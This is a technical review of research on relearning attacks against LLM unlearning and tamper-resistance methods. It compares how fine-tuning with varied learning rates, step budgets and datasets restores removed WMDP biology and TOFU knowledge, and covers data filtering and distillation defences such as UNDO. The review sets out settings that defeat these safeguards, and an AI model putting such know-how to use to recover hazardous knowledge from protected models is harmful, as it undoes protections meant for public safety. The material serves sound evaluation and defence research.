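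The team's explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the standard opening of the answer, "The full name of the author is...", and left the name itself largely intact. When they supplied that opening in the prompt, the unlearned model completed it with the correct name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Training on name questions about other authors would restore the opening, and the model would then produce the name.

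This is good evidence about TOFU, but the same-form set matches the test in both grammar and the kind of fact requested, so it retrains the model on the exact task that unlearning suppressed. A set with the same sentence pattern but a different kind of answer would help separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the task.

The team also tested Harry Potter questions, which draw on knowledge from pretraining. Fine-tuning on trivia about other fictional worlds restored the answers well, while fine-tuning on prose about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the prose contained answers to five of the ten questions. But the model was a base model with no chat training, and the trivia also taught it to answer questions briefly. Some scores ended above those of the original model, which suggests that part of the gain came from better question-answering. Fine-tuning the original model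 on the same trivia would show how large that part was.

Sentence form does not easily explain the German result from the 2024 paper. German prose has little in common with English research papers at the character level, yet training on it restored most of the lost accuracy. Topic can apparently matter a great deal in some settings, unless the German text taught the model new biology.

If the attack works because its data shares the form of the forget set, varying the forget set's wording should help. The team had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget-set questions before unlearning, which lowered their similarity to the same-form relearning set from 0.451 to 0.224. After 50 steps of unlearning, the attack recovered nothing. However, that relearning set matched the original wording, so it no longer closely resembled what the model had unlearned. A fair test of the defence would also attack with paraphrased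 questions about other authors.

Recovery also depends on the unlearning settings, as well as the relearning set. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used gradient ascent on the model Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests. With an unlearning rate of 5e-6, relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 9.1% to 80.0%, slightly above the original 78.9%. With a rate of 3e-5, forget-set accuracy reached only 2.1% after relearning, but retain-set accuracy was also just 1.8%, so the model was too damaged to support any conclusion about a relearning set.

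### LoRA and full fine-tuning at different learning rates

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* also reports that LoRA recovers forgotten names faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning, and suggests that LoRA is fast because it updates so few parameters. LoRA also broke TAR, which had been trained only against full fine-tuning.

The learning rates are another possible explanation. The team used 1e-4 for LoRA and 2e-6 for full fine-tuning. That 50-fold difference is within the typical range of 10 to 100 given in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). But the comparison is fair only if each rate suits its method equally well, and the team reports only one rate for each.

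Research on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that full fine-tuning had the worse learning rate. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in runs of under 100 steps. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found best rates of about 1e-3 for LoRA and 3e-5 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of roughly 33. The table uses these ratios to convert a LoRA rate of 1e-4 into the corresponding rates for full fine-tuning.

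| Estimate | LoRA rate / full rate | Full rate matching LoRA at 1e-4 | Compared with the 2e-6 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, longer runs | 10 | 1e-5 | 5 times higher |
| Thinking Machines, short runs | 15 | 6.7e-6 | 3.3 times higher |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 33 | 3e-6 | 1.5 times higher |

Even the smallest of these gaps could matter in a 47-step attack, because recovery rose sharply with the learning rate in Chen and colleagues' sweep. By O'Neill and colleagues' figures, the relearning comparison used a tenth of the best learning rate for LoRA and a fifteenth of the best rate for full fine-tuning.

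No fixed ratio between the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning can correct the comparison afterwards. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the ratio depends on how LoRA's matrices are initialized and scaled. The best LoRA rate was the same as for full fine-tuning in one setup and more than ten times higher in another.

Untuned learning rates can also favour full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points at rates chosen in advance, but a sweep then showed that both rates were four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, a difference larger than the original lead.

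A fair relearning comparison would use the same unlearned model, relearning set, batch size and number of steps for both methods. The tester would sweep the learning rate separately for each method, over a range wide enough that recovery falls on both sides of the best rate. The tester could then compare the methods' worst-case curves. Thinking Machines did the equivalent for ordinary training by plotting the lowest loss at each step across all learning rates.

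The tester should also repeat the best settings with several seeds, check the model's other abilities, and run both attacks on a model that was never taught the answers, because the faster attack may just be teaching them faster. If the claim is about computation, the tester should measure that instead of steps, because LoRA needs only about two-thirds as much computation per pass. LoRA might still be the better attack, but the existing comparison can't show whether it is.

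### What to report about the relearning set

A reader needs five facts about the relearning set to interpret a result. The same-form attack on TOFU shows what a useful record of these facts would look like.

| Item | Same-form attack on TOFU |
|---|---|
| Size | About 190 question-answer pairs |
| Source | TOFU's retain set |
| Overlap | None of the ten forgotten authors; never-taught model scores 0% after the attack |
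| Format | Questions and answers, with nearly the same wording as the test |
| Passes | About four |

The size and the number of passes are estimates. TOFU has 190 retained authors, and 47 steps with a batch size of 16 process 752 examples, which is about four passes over a set of 190.

Testers should describe overlap in the most detail, because "unrelated" can mean that the data contains none of the answers, none of the same people, or nothing on the same subject. They should say how they checked for overlap and, if available, give the score of a model that was never taught the material. They should also describe the format of both the relearning set and the data used for unlearning, since changing either can affect how closely the two match.

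The number of passes over the relearning data depends on the batch size and the size of the dataset as well as the number of steps. Hu and colleagues got their best result in the fictitious-author test after 30 steps with a batch size of 8, so the model processed 240 examples, but they don't give the size of the set. That would be 24 passes over a set of 10 pairs or 2.4 passes over a set of 100.

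## Budgets from 16 steps to 10,000 steps

Two evaluations from 2025 tried to restore biology knowledge with budgets at opposite ends of the published range. Che and colleagues attacked unlearned models for 1 to 50 steps and broke almost every method they tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data without most of the relevant biology, attacked them for 10,000 steps, and found that the models were still resistant. Their attack used 625 times as many steps as a 16-step attack but about 4,000 times as much computation, so step counts alone understate the difference.

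### Nine short attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods and saved eight snapshots during each method's training. They also included the model the TAR team released, for a total of 65 models.

The tests also covered four methods besides RMU, RepNoise, TAR and gradient difference. RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during unlearning, so that the unlearning has to work despite the interference. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject. Circuit breaking pushes activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. PB&J (PullBack & proJect) alters activations to hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible and on other text as little as possible.

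The team used these nine fine-tuning attacks:

| Weights trained | Relearning set | Examples | Batch size | Learning rate | Epochs | Steps listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Forget | 400 | 16 | 2e-5 | 2 | 25 |
| All | Forget | 64 | 8 | 2e-5 | 2 | 16 |
| All | Retain | 64 | 64 | 5e-5 | 2 | 2 |
| All | Retain | 64 | 64 | 5e-5 | 1 | 1 |
| LoRA | Forget | 400 | 8 | 5e-5 | 1 | 50 |
| LoRA | Retain | 400 | 8 | 5e-5 | 1 | 50 |
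| LoRA | Forget | 64 | 8 | 1e-4 | 2 | 16 |
| LoRA | Retain | 64 | 8 | 1e-4 | 2 | 16 |
| LoRA | Wikipedia | 400 | 8 | 5e-5 | 1 | 50 |

By the earlier formula, the 25 steps in the top row should be 50, unless the attack used a single epoch or a batch size of 32. A larger mismatch is that Che and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but only five of the nine rows fit that description. The 128 examples are presumably 64 distinct examples, each counted once in each of two epochs.

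These errors don't undermine the main finding, because a single step was often enough to recover the knowledge. The one-step attack used 64 ordinary biology papers from the retain set, each cut to at most 512 tokens, and raised WMDP biology accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on at most 32,768 tokens of harmless text can hardly have taught the models that much biology, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

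The next table gives results for the best snapshot of each method. The tampering column shows the highest score from any attack on the weights or activations. Writing quality is the score on MT-Bench, a test with long answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | WMDP biology before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
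| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Seven of the eight methods lost at least 31 points of their effect. TAR was the exception, but its model could barely write, as other re-tests also found. This damage alone doesn't explain why TAR kept more of its effect, since gradient difference harmed the model's writing just as badly and still lost almost all of its effect.

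### Fine-tuning as a guide to other attacks

Testing with prompts alone would have made these methods look much more effective. Five of the eight models gained 3 points or less from the best of five prompt attacks, which included automated searches for text that elicits answers. The searches also took more computation than fine-tuning. Two needed thousands of passes through the model, while Che and colleagues count 1 to 16 for fine-tuning.

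They therefore examined whether a developer could use fine-tuning to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, then contributed a private attack whose details most of the team didn't know. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

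Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can recover, but not a precise one. Che and colleagues used the results of four other attacks to predict the result of the worst prompt attack on a model. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Nearly all of the 65 models are snapshots from eight training runs on one base model, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. Recovery on WMDP also mostly predicted recovery on the Institute's own biology test only weakly.

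Across the 65 models, the results of LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than the results of prompt attacks and activation attacks were. A tester who runs only LoRA or only full fine-tuning can't assume that the other would give the same result.

### Models that never read the material

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning the knowledge in the first place. They made a list of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier in the final stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

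Before testing them, the team found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score far above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They removed 405 questions that three language models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

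| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| 868 multiple-choice questions | 43% | 35% |
| 1,076 questions with answers rated separately | 36% | 24% |

The filtering worked, but the gaps of 8 and 12 points are small compared with the 44 points that RMU removed in the earlier tests. The unfiltered model had little biology knowledge to begin with, because the team stopped training once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. Small gaps make partial recovery harder to detect, since the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points with 868 questions.

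The attack ran for two epochs on the WMDP biology forget set, with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 2e-5 and up to 2,048 tokens per example. The set was split into about 80,000 examples, so the attack took about 80,000 × 2 / 16 = 10,000 steps. The model processed 305 million tokens in total, about half of them distinct.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to the unfiltered model. They chose circuit breaking because it had the best overall score in Che and colleagues' tests, and left out TAR because it was delicate, damaging and needed a lot of compute. On both versions of the test, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than the circuit-broken ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the advantage at more than tenfold. The 10,000 steps are the length of the attack, not the point at which filtering failed, so a longer attack might have recovered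 more.

The filtered model also serves as a never-taught model, and few of those exist at this size. The circuit-broken model reached high scores much sooner, so it had probably kept most of what it learned in pretraining. But the filter also removed a lot of harmless biology. A model missing only the targeted knowledge would know more of the background and might learn that knowledge faster, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much circuit breaking left behind.

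### Two LoRA runs and two full runs

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with LoRA and twice with full fine-tuning, and published only the mean and standard deviation of the four runs. Readers therefore can't tell which method was stronger or what result the strongest run reached. If both LoRA runs ended at 30% and both full fine-tuning runs at 40%, the curve would show 35% with a band of 5 points on either side. It would show the same if the two methods' results were swapped.

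The LoRA runs may well have been weaker than the full fine-tuning runs, because the paper gives a single learning rate for both methods. Thinking Machines found that in ordinary training the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If that also holds here, a rate of 2e-5 that suits full fine-tuning is too low for LoRA. When Hossain and colleagues searched for settings separately for each method, the two did almost equally well at breaking refusal safeguards, with mean harm scores of 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. Better-tuned LoRA runs might have raised the average curves for both the filtered and the circuit-broken models.

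In a side experiment that added false biology documents to the training data, O'Brien and colleagues found that warmup stabilised the attacks and made them slightly stronger. They don't report a learning-rate sweep for the main attack, but they warn that a different attack would probably recover more.

### The attack that filtering resisted less well

Filtering did best in every tampering test except an attack on the model's activations. This attack left the weights unchanged and added a fixed disturbance at five layers, tuned to make the model answer 32 practice questions correctly. It then applied the same disturbance to the test questions. The model with circuit breaking and LAT resisted this attack better than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but worse when the model had to rate each answer separately.

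O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests from the disturbance. This is plausible because 32 questions can't contain much biology, and the advantage disappeared when the model was no longer shown the options together. If they are right, part of the apparent recovery in other multiple-choice experiments could also come from tricks, particularly when the relearning set consists of questions. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on papers, and most of their recovered scores were well above the 46% that a model can get by picking the longest answer.

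Combining filtering with circuit breaking improved resistance to the activation attack. No combination withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then asked it questions alongside a passage containing the answer.

### How much is a step?

The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 305 million tokens, or about 30,000 per step. With a batch size of 64 instead of 16, the same data would have taken 2,500 steps. With Che and colleagues' usual batch of eight examples, each cut to 512 tokens, it would have taken about 74,000. The reported resistance could therefore have been 2,500 steps or 74,000 steps even if the attacker used the same text.

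The table compares the attack with one of the 16-step attacks. It lists computation in arithmetic operations, using the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Unit | Che and colleagues, full fine-tuning | O'Brien and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 16 | 10,000 | 625 |
| Distinct examples | 64 | 80,000 | 1,250 |
| Tokens processed | At most 65,536 | 305 million | 4,650 |
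| Operations | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 4,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues collected the budgets of earlier attacks on biology knowledge, including one by Łucki and colleagues (2024). The last column below is their figure for batch size times their figure for steps. Because they list the largest value of each setting separately, the product can be too high when the longest attack didn't use the largest batch.

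| Attack | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Batch size × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
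| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Łucki and colleagues ran three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues but processed less than a twentieth as many examples. The *Deep Ignorance* attack ran ten times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' attack, but it processed 2.5 times as many examples and used only 1.6 times as many distinct examples.

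Several entries are also too low. Fan and colleagues used up to 60 samples, and Che and colleagues' own settings go up to 400 examples and 50 steps. The first version of the TAR paper included attacks of 5,000 steps. The attacks that Qi and colleagues re-tested used two batch sizes, the smaller of which was 32. If the 5,000-step attacks also used 32, they processed 160,000 examples, as many as the *Deep Ignorance* attack.

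Steps count updates to the weights, which matters because the learning rate limits the size of each update. The number of distinct examples measures how much material the attacker has to find. Tokens measure how much text the model processes, but researchers count them in different ways. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which ran 96 attacks of 3,375 steps each on refusal safeguards, counts only the tokens in the answers the model trains on. It warns that this count measures exposure to the data, not total compute.

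Budgets measured in computation can be compared across models of different sizes and different kinds of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) recommends this measure for prompt attacks because the number of operations, unlike running time, doesn't depend on the hardware or on how the attacker batches the work. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Pretraining one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 1,800 times as many tokens as attacking it, but only about 460 times as many GPU-hours, probably because the attack used the chips less efficiently.

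One way around the problem is to compare against a model that was never taught the subject. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a subject during pretraining, and reports how many fine-tuning tokens an attacker needs compared with a model trained on filtered data. In the best result, the attacker needed 3.05 times as many tokens, and the model's predictions on general text were slightly worse. If the attack is the same for both models, the effect of batch size largely cancels out. A ratio above 1 means the model learns the subject more slowly than one trained without it. That may be useful protection, but something must be obstructing the learning, and a different learning rate might get around it.

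### Authors' claims and outside re-tests

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while tests by other teams support only several hundred steps for the best methods.

The comparison switches from examples to steps, which may exaggerate the gap. At a batch size of 64, 300 steps process 19,200 examples, so a defense paper's claim of resistance to "tens of thousands of examples" and a re-test's finding of resistance to "several hundred steps" could describe the same attack.

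Changing units doesn't explain everything, though, because the original claim for TAR was already in steps, and attacks of 1,000 steps, rather than thousands, broke the safeguard in the re-test. The figure of several hundred is also a judgement based on re-tests with different models, data and batch sizes. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit lower, at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". He worked on both evaluations compared here, so his assessment isn't independent of them.

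Many defense papers still use small budgets. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) limits the attacker to 400 samples and 150 steps because it assumes that attackers have about as much computing power as a realistic user of an online model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a "stress test" with 100 samples, 100 LoRA steps and one learning rate. After this attack, Qwen3-8B unlearned with the paper's own method scored 58.4% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.8% before unlearning. That is 84% of the original score after subtracting chance accuracy from both, so even this small attack removed most of the method's effect.

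An outside test of the *Deep Ignorance* models shows that the settings can matter more than the number of steps. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled the weights without changing the models' outputs. For example, an attention layer multiplies queries by keys, so multiplying the queries by 8 and dividing the keys by 8 doesn't change the result.

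Rescaling weights changes how fast they learn during fine-tuning, even when the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose a weight w becomes w′ = αw, and another part of the model divides by α to compensate. The gradient for w′ is then 1/α times the old one. A step of plain SGD at learning rate η changes w′ by η/α times the old gradient, which is equivalent to changing w by η/α² times that gradient. With α = 8, the weights multiplied by 8 learn 64 times more slowly, and those divided by 8 learn 64 times faster.

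The test used the same attack each time, 293 steps of plain SGD. Rescaling by 8 raised the strongly filtered model's final accuracy on held-out questions by 8.7 points, and rescaling by 1/24 lowered the unfiltered model's by 17.3 points. Neither change added or removed any knowledge, so a model can look more resistant over a fixed number of steps without having forgotten anything. The result doesn't contradict the 10,000-step finding, because AdamW adjusts for the size of the gradient and would weaken the effect.

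### What a determined attacker has to spend

O'Brien and colleagues largely accept the objection that a step count is a poor measure of an attacker's costs. They argue that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run thousands more. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. At the same price, a search that ran 40 configurations at full length would cost about $5,400, and pretraining one of the models would cost about $62,500. Casper and colleagues suggest that even attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

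Obtaining data is the more promising obstacle to an attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But the forget set consists of published papers, and that sum also covered questions written by experts, so the text alone presumably cost much less. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need to find data would hold an attacker back.

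An attacker may also have easier options than a long fine-tuning run. Without fine-tuning, the filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another open model, scored 65% on the 868 questions without any attack, compared with 43% for the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model. Filtering one model makes an attacker's work harder only if no equally capable unfiltered model is available to download.

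Step counts are still useful for some purposes. A successful attack shows that recovery takes no more than the number of steps it used, so Che and colleagues' one-step result is conclusive for the six methods it broke. A failed attack, however long, doesn't establish a minimum. Step counts are also more informative about accidental recovery, since ordinary users stop when their own task is done. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text with the same settings as the main attack, the filtered models' biology scores didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

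A direct test of the claim about data would give the attacker 100, 1,000 or 10,000 distinct documents and as many passes over them as helped. If 1,000 documents restored nearly as much knowledge as all 24,453 in the forget set, the need for data would be a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work how the effort of building a dataset relates to the attack's success.

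## Relearning curves at several learning rates: the distillation experiments

O'Brien and colleagues ran their 10,000-step attack at one learning rate, so their curves can't show whether another rate would have restored the knowledge sooner. Lee and colleagues attacked their small language and arithmetic models at ten learning rates each. Training these models also took little enough compute that the team could make a version that was never taught the knowledge, for comparison.

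### Removing Korean and multiplication

The language models have 100 million parameters and use a scaled-down version of the design of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Lee and colleagues trained the original model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained the never-taught model on only the English. The test measures prediction loss on 500,000 unseen tokens of each language. A falling loss on Korean means the model is recovering Korean.

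Lee and colleagues trained the arithmetic models, which have 300 million parameters, on equations and short word problems mixed with English text. They aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The original model answered about 87% of both kinds of problem correctly. For the never-taught model, they replaced the multiplication and division problems with more English text.

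The arithmetic results are hard to interpret without the never-taught model, because any model will learn some of the test answers during the attack. The multiplication problems use only numbers from 1 to 20, so there are just 400 possible pairs, and the attack data must contain most of the products on the test. In an online discussion of the paper, Lee and colleagues said that the never-taught model reached 50% under the strongest attack.

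### From ten runs to one curve

Each attack lasted 500 steps. The language models trained on about 8 million tokens of Korean. The arithmetic models trained on about 2 million tokens, a quarter of them from multiplication and division problems and the rest from English text. Lee and colleagues repeated the attack at ten learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3, a range that includes 4e-4, the rate they had originally used to train the models. They tested each model every five steps, which gives 100 scores per run and 1,000 per model. The worst-case curve plots the best of the ten scores at each tested step.

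The invented example below uses three rates to attack a model that has unlearned multiplication. The figures are accuracy on multiplication problems.

| Steps | 1e-5 | 1e-4 | 1e-3 | Average | Worst-case curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 6% | 30% | 54% | 30% | 54% |
| 200 | 12% | 66% | 48% | 42% | 66% |
| 500 | 27% | 81% | 42% | 50% | 81% |

The highest learning rate recovers the most at 50 steps but then starts to damage the model, and by 200 steps the middle rate recovers more. A tester who ran only 1e-3 would see recovery rise to 54% and then fall, and would miss the 81%. One who ran only 1e-4 would find the highest recovery at 500 steps but would report 30% at 50 steps, when an attacker with that budget could reach 54%.

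The average depends on how many ineffective learning rates the tester includes. Adding a fourth run at 1e-6 that stays at 2% would lower the final average from 50% to 38% without making the model any safer, but it wouldn't change the worst-case curve. The 81% endpoint would be the same even if the model had recovered nothing for the first 400 steps, although the area under the curve would be much smaller.

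Some papers reduce the search to one number. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports the highest recovery at any point in the attack across three learning rates. Taking the maximum guards against a poor choice of rate, but readers can't see how many steps the recovery took. In the paper's attack on forget-set data, the highest rate is only ten times the lowest, whereas in Lee and colleagues' sweep it is a thousand times the lowest.

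However, a worst-case curve combines several runs. In the example, the 54% and the 81% come from different ones, and an attacker who doesn't know the best rate must try several. Trying all ten of Lee and colleagues' rates for 500 steps each takes 5,000 steps. The score at step 50 represents a real 50-step attack only if the learning rate doesn't follow a decay schedule planned for 500 steps. Lee and colleagues list one step of warmup and no decay.

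### Identical outputs, different relearning

The team first used these curves to test an ideal form of unlearning, in which the model ends up with the same outputs as one that never learned the material. They did this by distillation, which trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

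KL = Σ p(token) · log( p(token) / q(token) )

where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The sum is zero only when the two models agree on every token.

The never-taught model was the teacher. One student started as the original model, with its knowledge of Korean or multiplication intact, and the other started from random weights. Both trained on the full mixture of text, including the forget data, until their divergence from the teacher was close to zero. Under attack, the student that started as the original model relearned much faster than the teacher, while the randomly initialized student relearned at about the teacher's speed.

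The same gap appeared at every learning rate and on the worst-case curves. A gap measured at a single rate could have arisen just because that rate happened to suit one of the models.

The result for the randomly initialised student also rules out the possibility that distillation itself makes a model easy to retrain. The student that began as the original had trained on more text in total, which might help it learn anything faster, not only Korean. This explanation is harder to exclude, but fine-tuning all three models on a language none of them had seen would test it.

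A test that compared answers or losses on ordinary text would have rated the two students equally free of Korean and been wrong about one of them. Unusual prompts might have revealed a difference, because the matching used ordinary text.

The two students' outputs were nearly but not exactly identical, so some trace of the knowledge might have survived in the differences. Theory suggests that even identical outputs wouldn't rule out surviving knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that classifiers with identical outputs can have different internal activations. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show what happens to such models when training resumes, in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*

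Suppose a model's output is one internal feature multiplied by a final weight. One model computes 1 × 6 and another computes 3 × 2, so both output 6, and no output test could distinguish them before a training step. The step changes the final weight in proportion to the feature, and the change in output is that weight change multiplied by the feature again. The second model's output therefore moves 3² = 9 times as far as the first's.

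The general result covers models with many features. Let A and B be two models that agree on every input, and take one training step on example i that changes only their final weights. Then

Σᵢ ‖Fᴬᵢ − Fᴮᵢ‖² / (η² ‖gᵢ‖²) = ‖ΦᴬΦᴬᵀ − ΦᴮΦᴮᵀ‖²

Fᵢ is the table of a model's predictions after the step, η is the learning rate, and gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the model's output. Each row of Φ lists a model's feature values for one input. The left side measures how much the models' predictions differ after the step, and the right side measures how much their features differed before it.

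Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers. Models whose features on the forgotten images differed more from a retrained model's also differed more from that model after partial relearning. Directly correcting the features generally brought the models closer together, so the features probably cause at least part of the difference.

### Distilling an unlearned model

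A developer who already had a never-taught model would use it directly, so Lee and colleagues replaced the never-taught teacher with an unlearned one and trained a randomly initialized student on its outputs. They made the unlearned teachers with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given forget-set text.

MaxEnt raised the Korean loss from 3.47 to 12.38, while the English loss rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of ln(256,000), or about 12.45. The teacher's predictions on Korean text were therefore almost uninformative, and a student could learn very little Korean from them.

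In both settings and with all three methods, the distilled models relearned more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and some came close to the never-taught model. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still answered 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems correctly and had fallen to 62% on addition and subtraction. The MaxEnt teacher scored 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

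This approach needs far fewer labels than filtering. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, and the distillation step used none. A developer would have to label all of the data to filter it.

A teacher can still pass on knowledge that rarely appears in its answers, because its probabilities also carry information about answers it ranks lower. Lee and colleagues give the example of a company with data centres in two places. If the teacher has learned both locations, it gives a high probability to each of them even when the text names only one, so the student learns both. In one of their preliminary experiments, a small story-writing model unlearned how to write stories involving trees, but a student distilled from it was still vulnerable to relearning.

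Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) isolated this effect in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*. They trained a small teacher network to memorise points with random labels from three classes, then trained students on the class probabilities it produced for 60% of the points. The students correctly labelled about 50% of the points they had not seen, compared with about 30% for students trained on the labels alone. Since the labels were random, the extra accuracy must have come from the teacher's probabilities. The teacher had not unlearned anything, so a thoroughly unlearned teacher should leak less.

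### Adding noise instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights takes about as long as training a new model. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student as a damaged copy of the unlearned model. The damaged weights are

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed is the unlearned model's weights and N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialise a new network. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model remains. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of −0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.182. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weights.

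The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged unlearned model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once. Lee and colleagues kept β at 0.1, tried values of α up to 0.8, and scored each result with

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the removed material after the attack. A score of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and 1 means the model resists as well as a never-taught one. For example, if the attack brings the unlearned model to 85%, the never-taught model to 50% and the UNDO model to 67.5%, the score is 0.5.

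More damage made the models more resistant but also made distillation take longer. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful difference. After 40 and 500 attack steps, UNDO kept its effect better than SAM and RepNoise in both settings.

The UNDO student is a damaged copy of its teacher, so their weights share some structure, which may help hidden knowledge pass between them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to count letters and had it answer instructions unrelated to letters or spelling. Training a copy of the original model on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%. Training on the original model's answers did not help.

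That result may not apply to UNDO, because the teacher in the experiment was good at counting letters, whereas an unlearned teacher has stopped using the skill it was meant to unlearn. However, starting the student from random weights might not remove the risk. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that this kind of hidden transfer can happen even when the teacher and student started from different weights.

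### What the compute figure leaves out

Lee and colleagues claim in the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was as resistant as the never-taught model and used 60 to 80% of the compute needed to retrain on filtered data. They measured compute in training steps, but a distillation step takes more work because the teacher must also process the text.

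Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The teacher runs only a forward pass, which adds two operations, so a distillation step takes about a third more computation than an ordinary step on the same amount of text. The arithmetic experiments used equal batch sizes for both kinds of training, so 60 to 80% of the steps would amount to 80 to 107% of the computation, and the saving could disappear. For the language models, the listed batch sizes were smaller in distillation than in the original training, so the true saving may be larger than the saving in steps.

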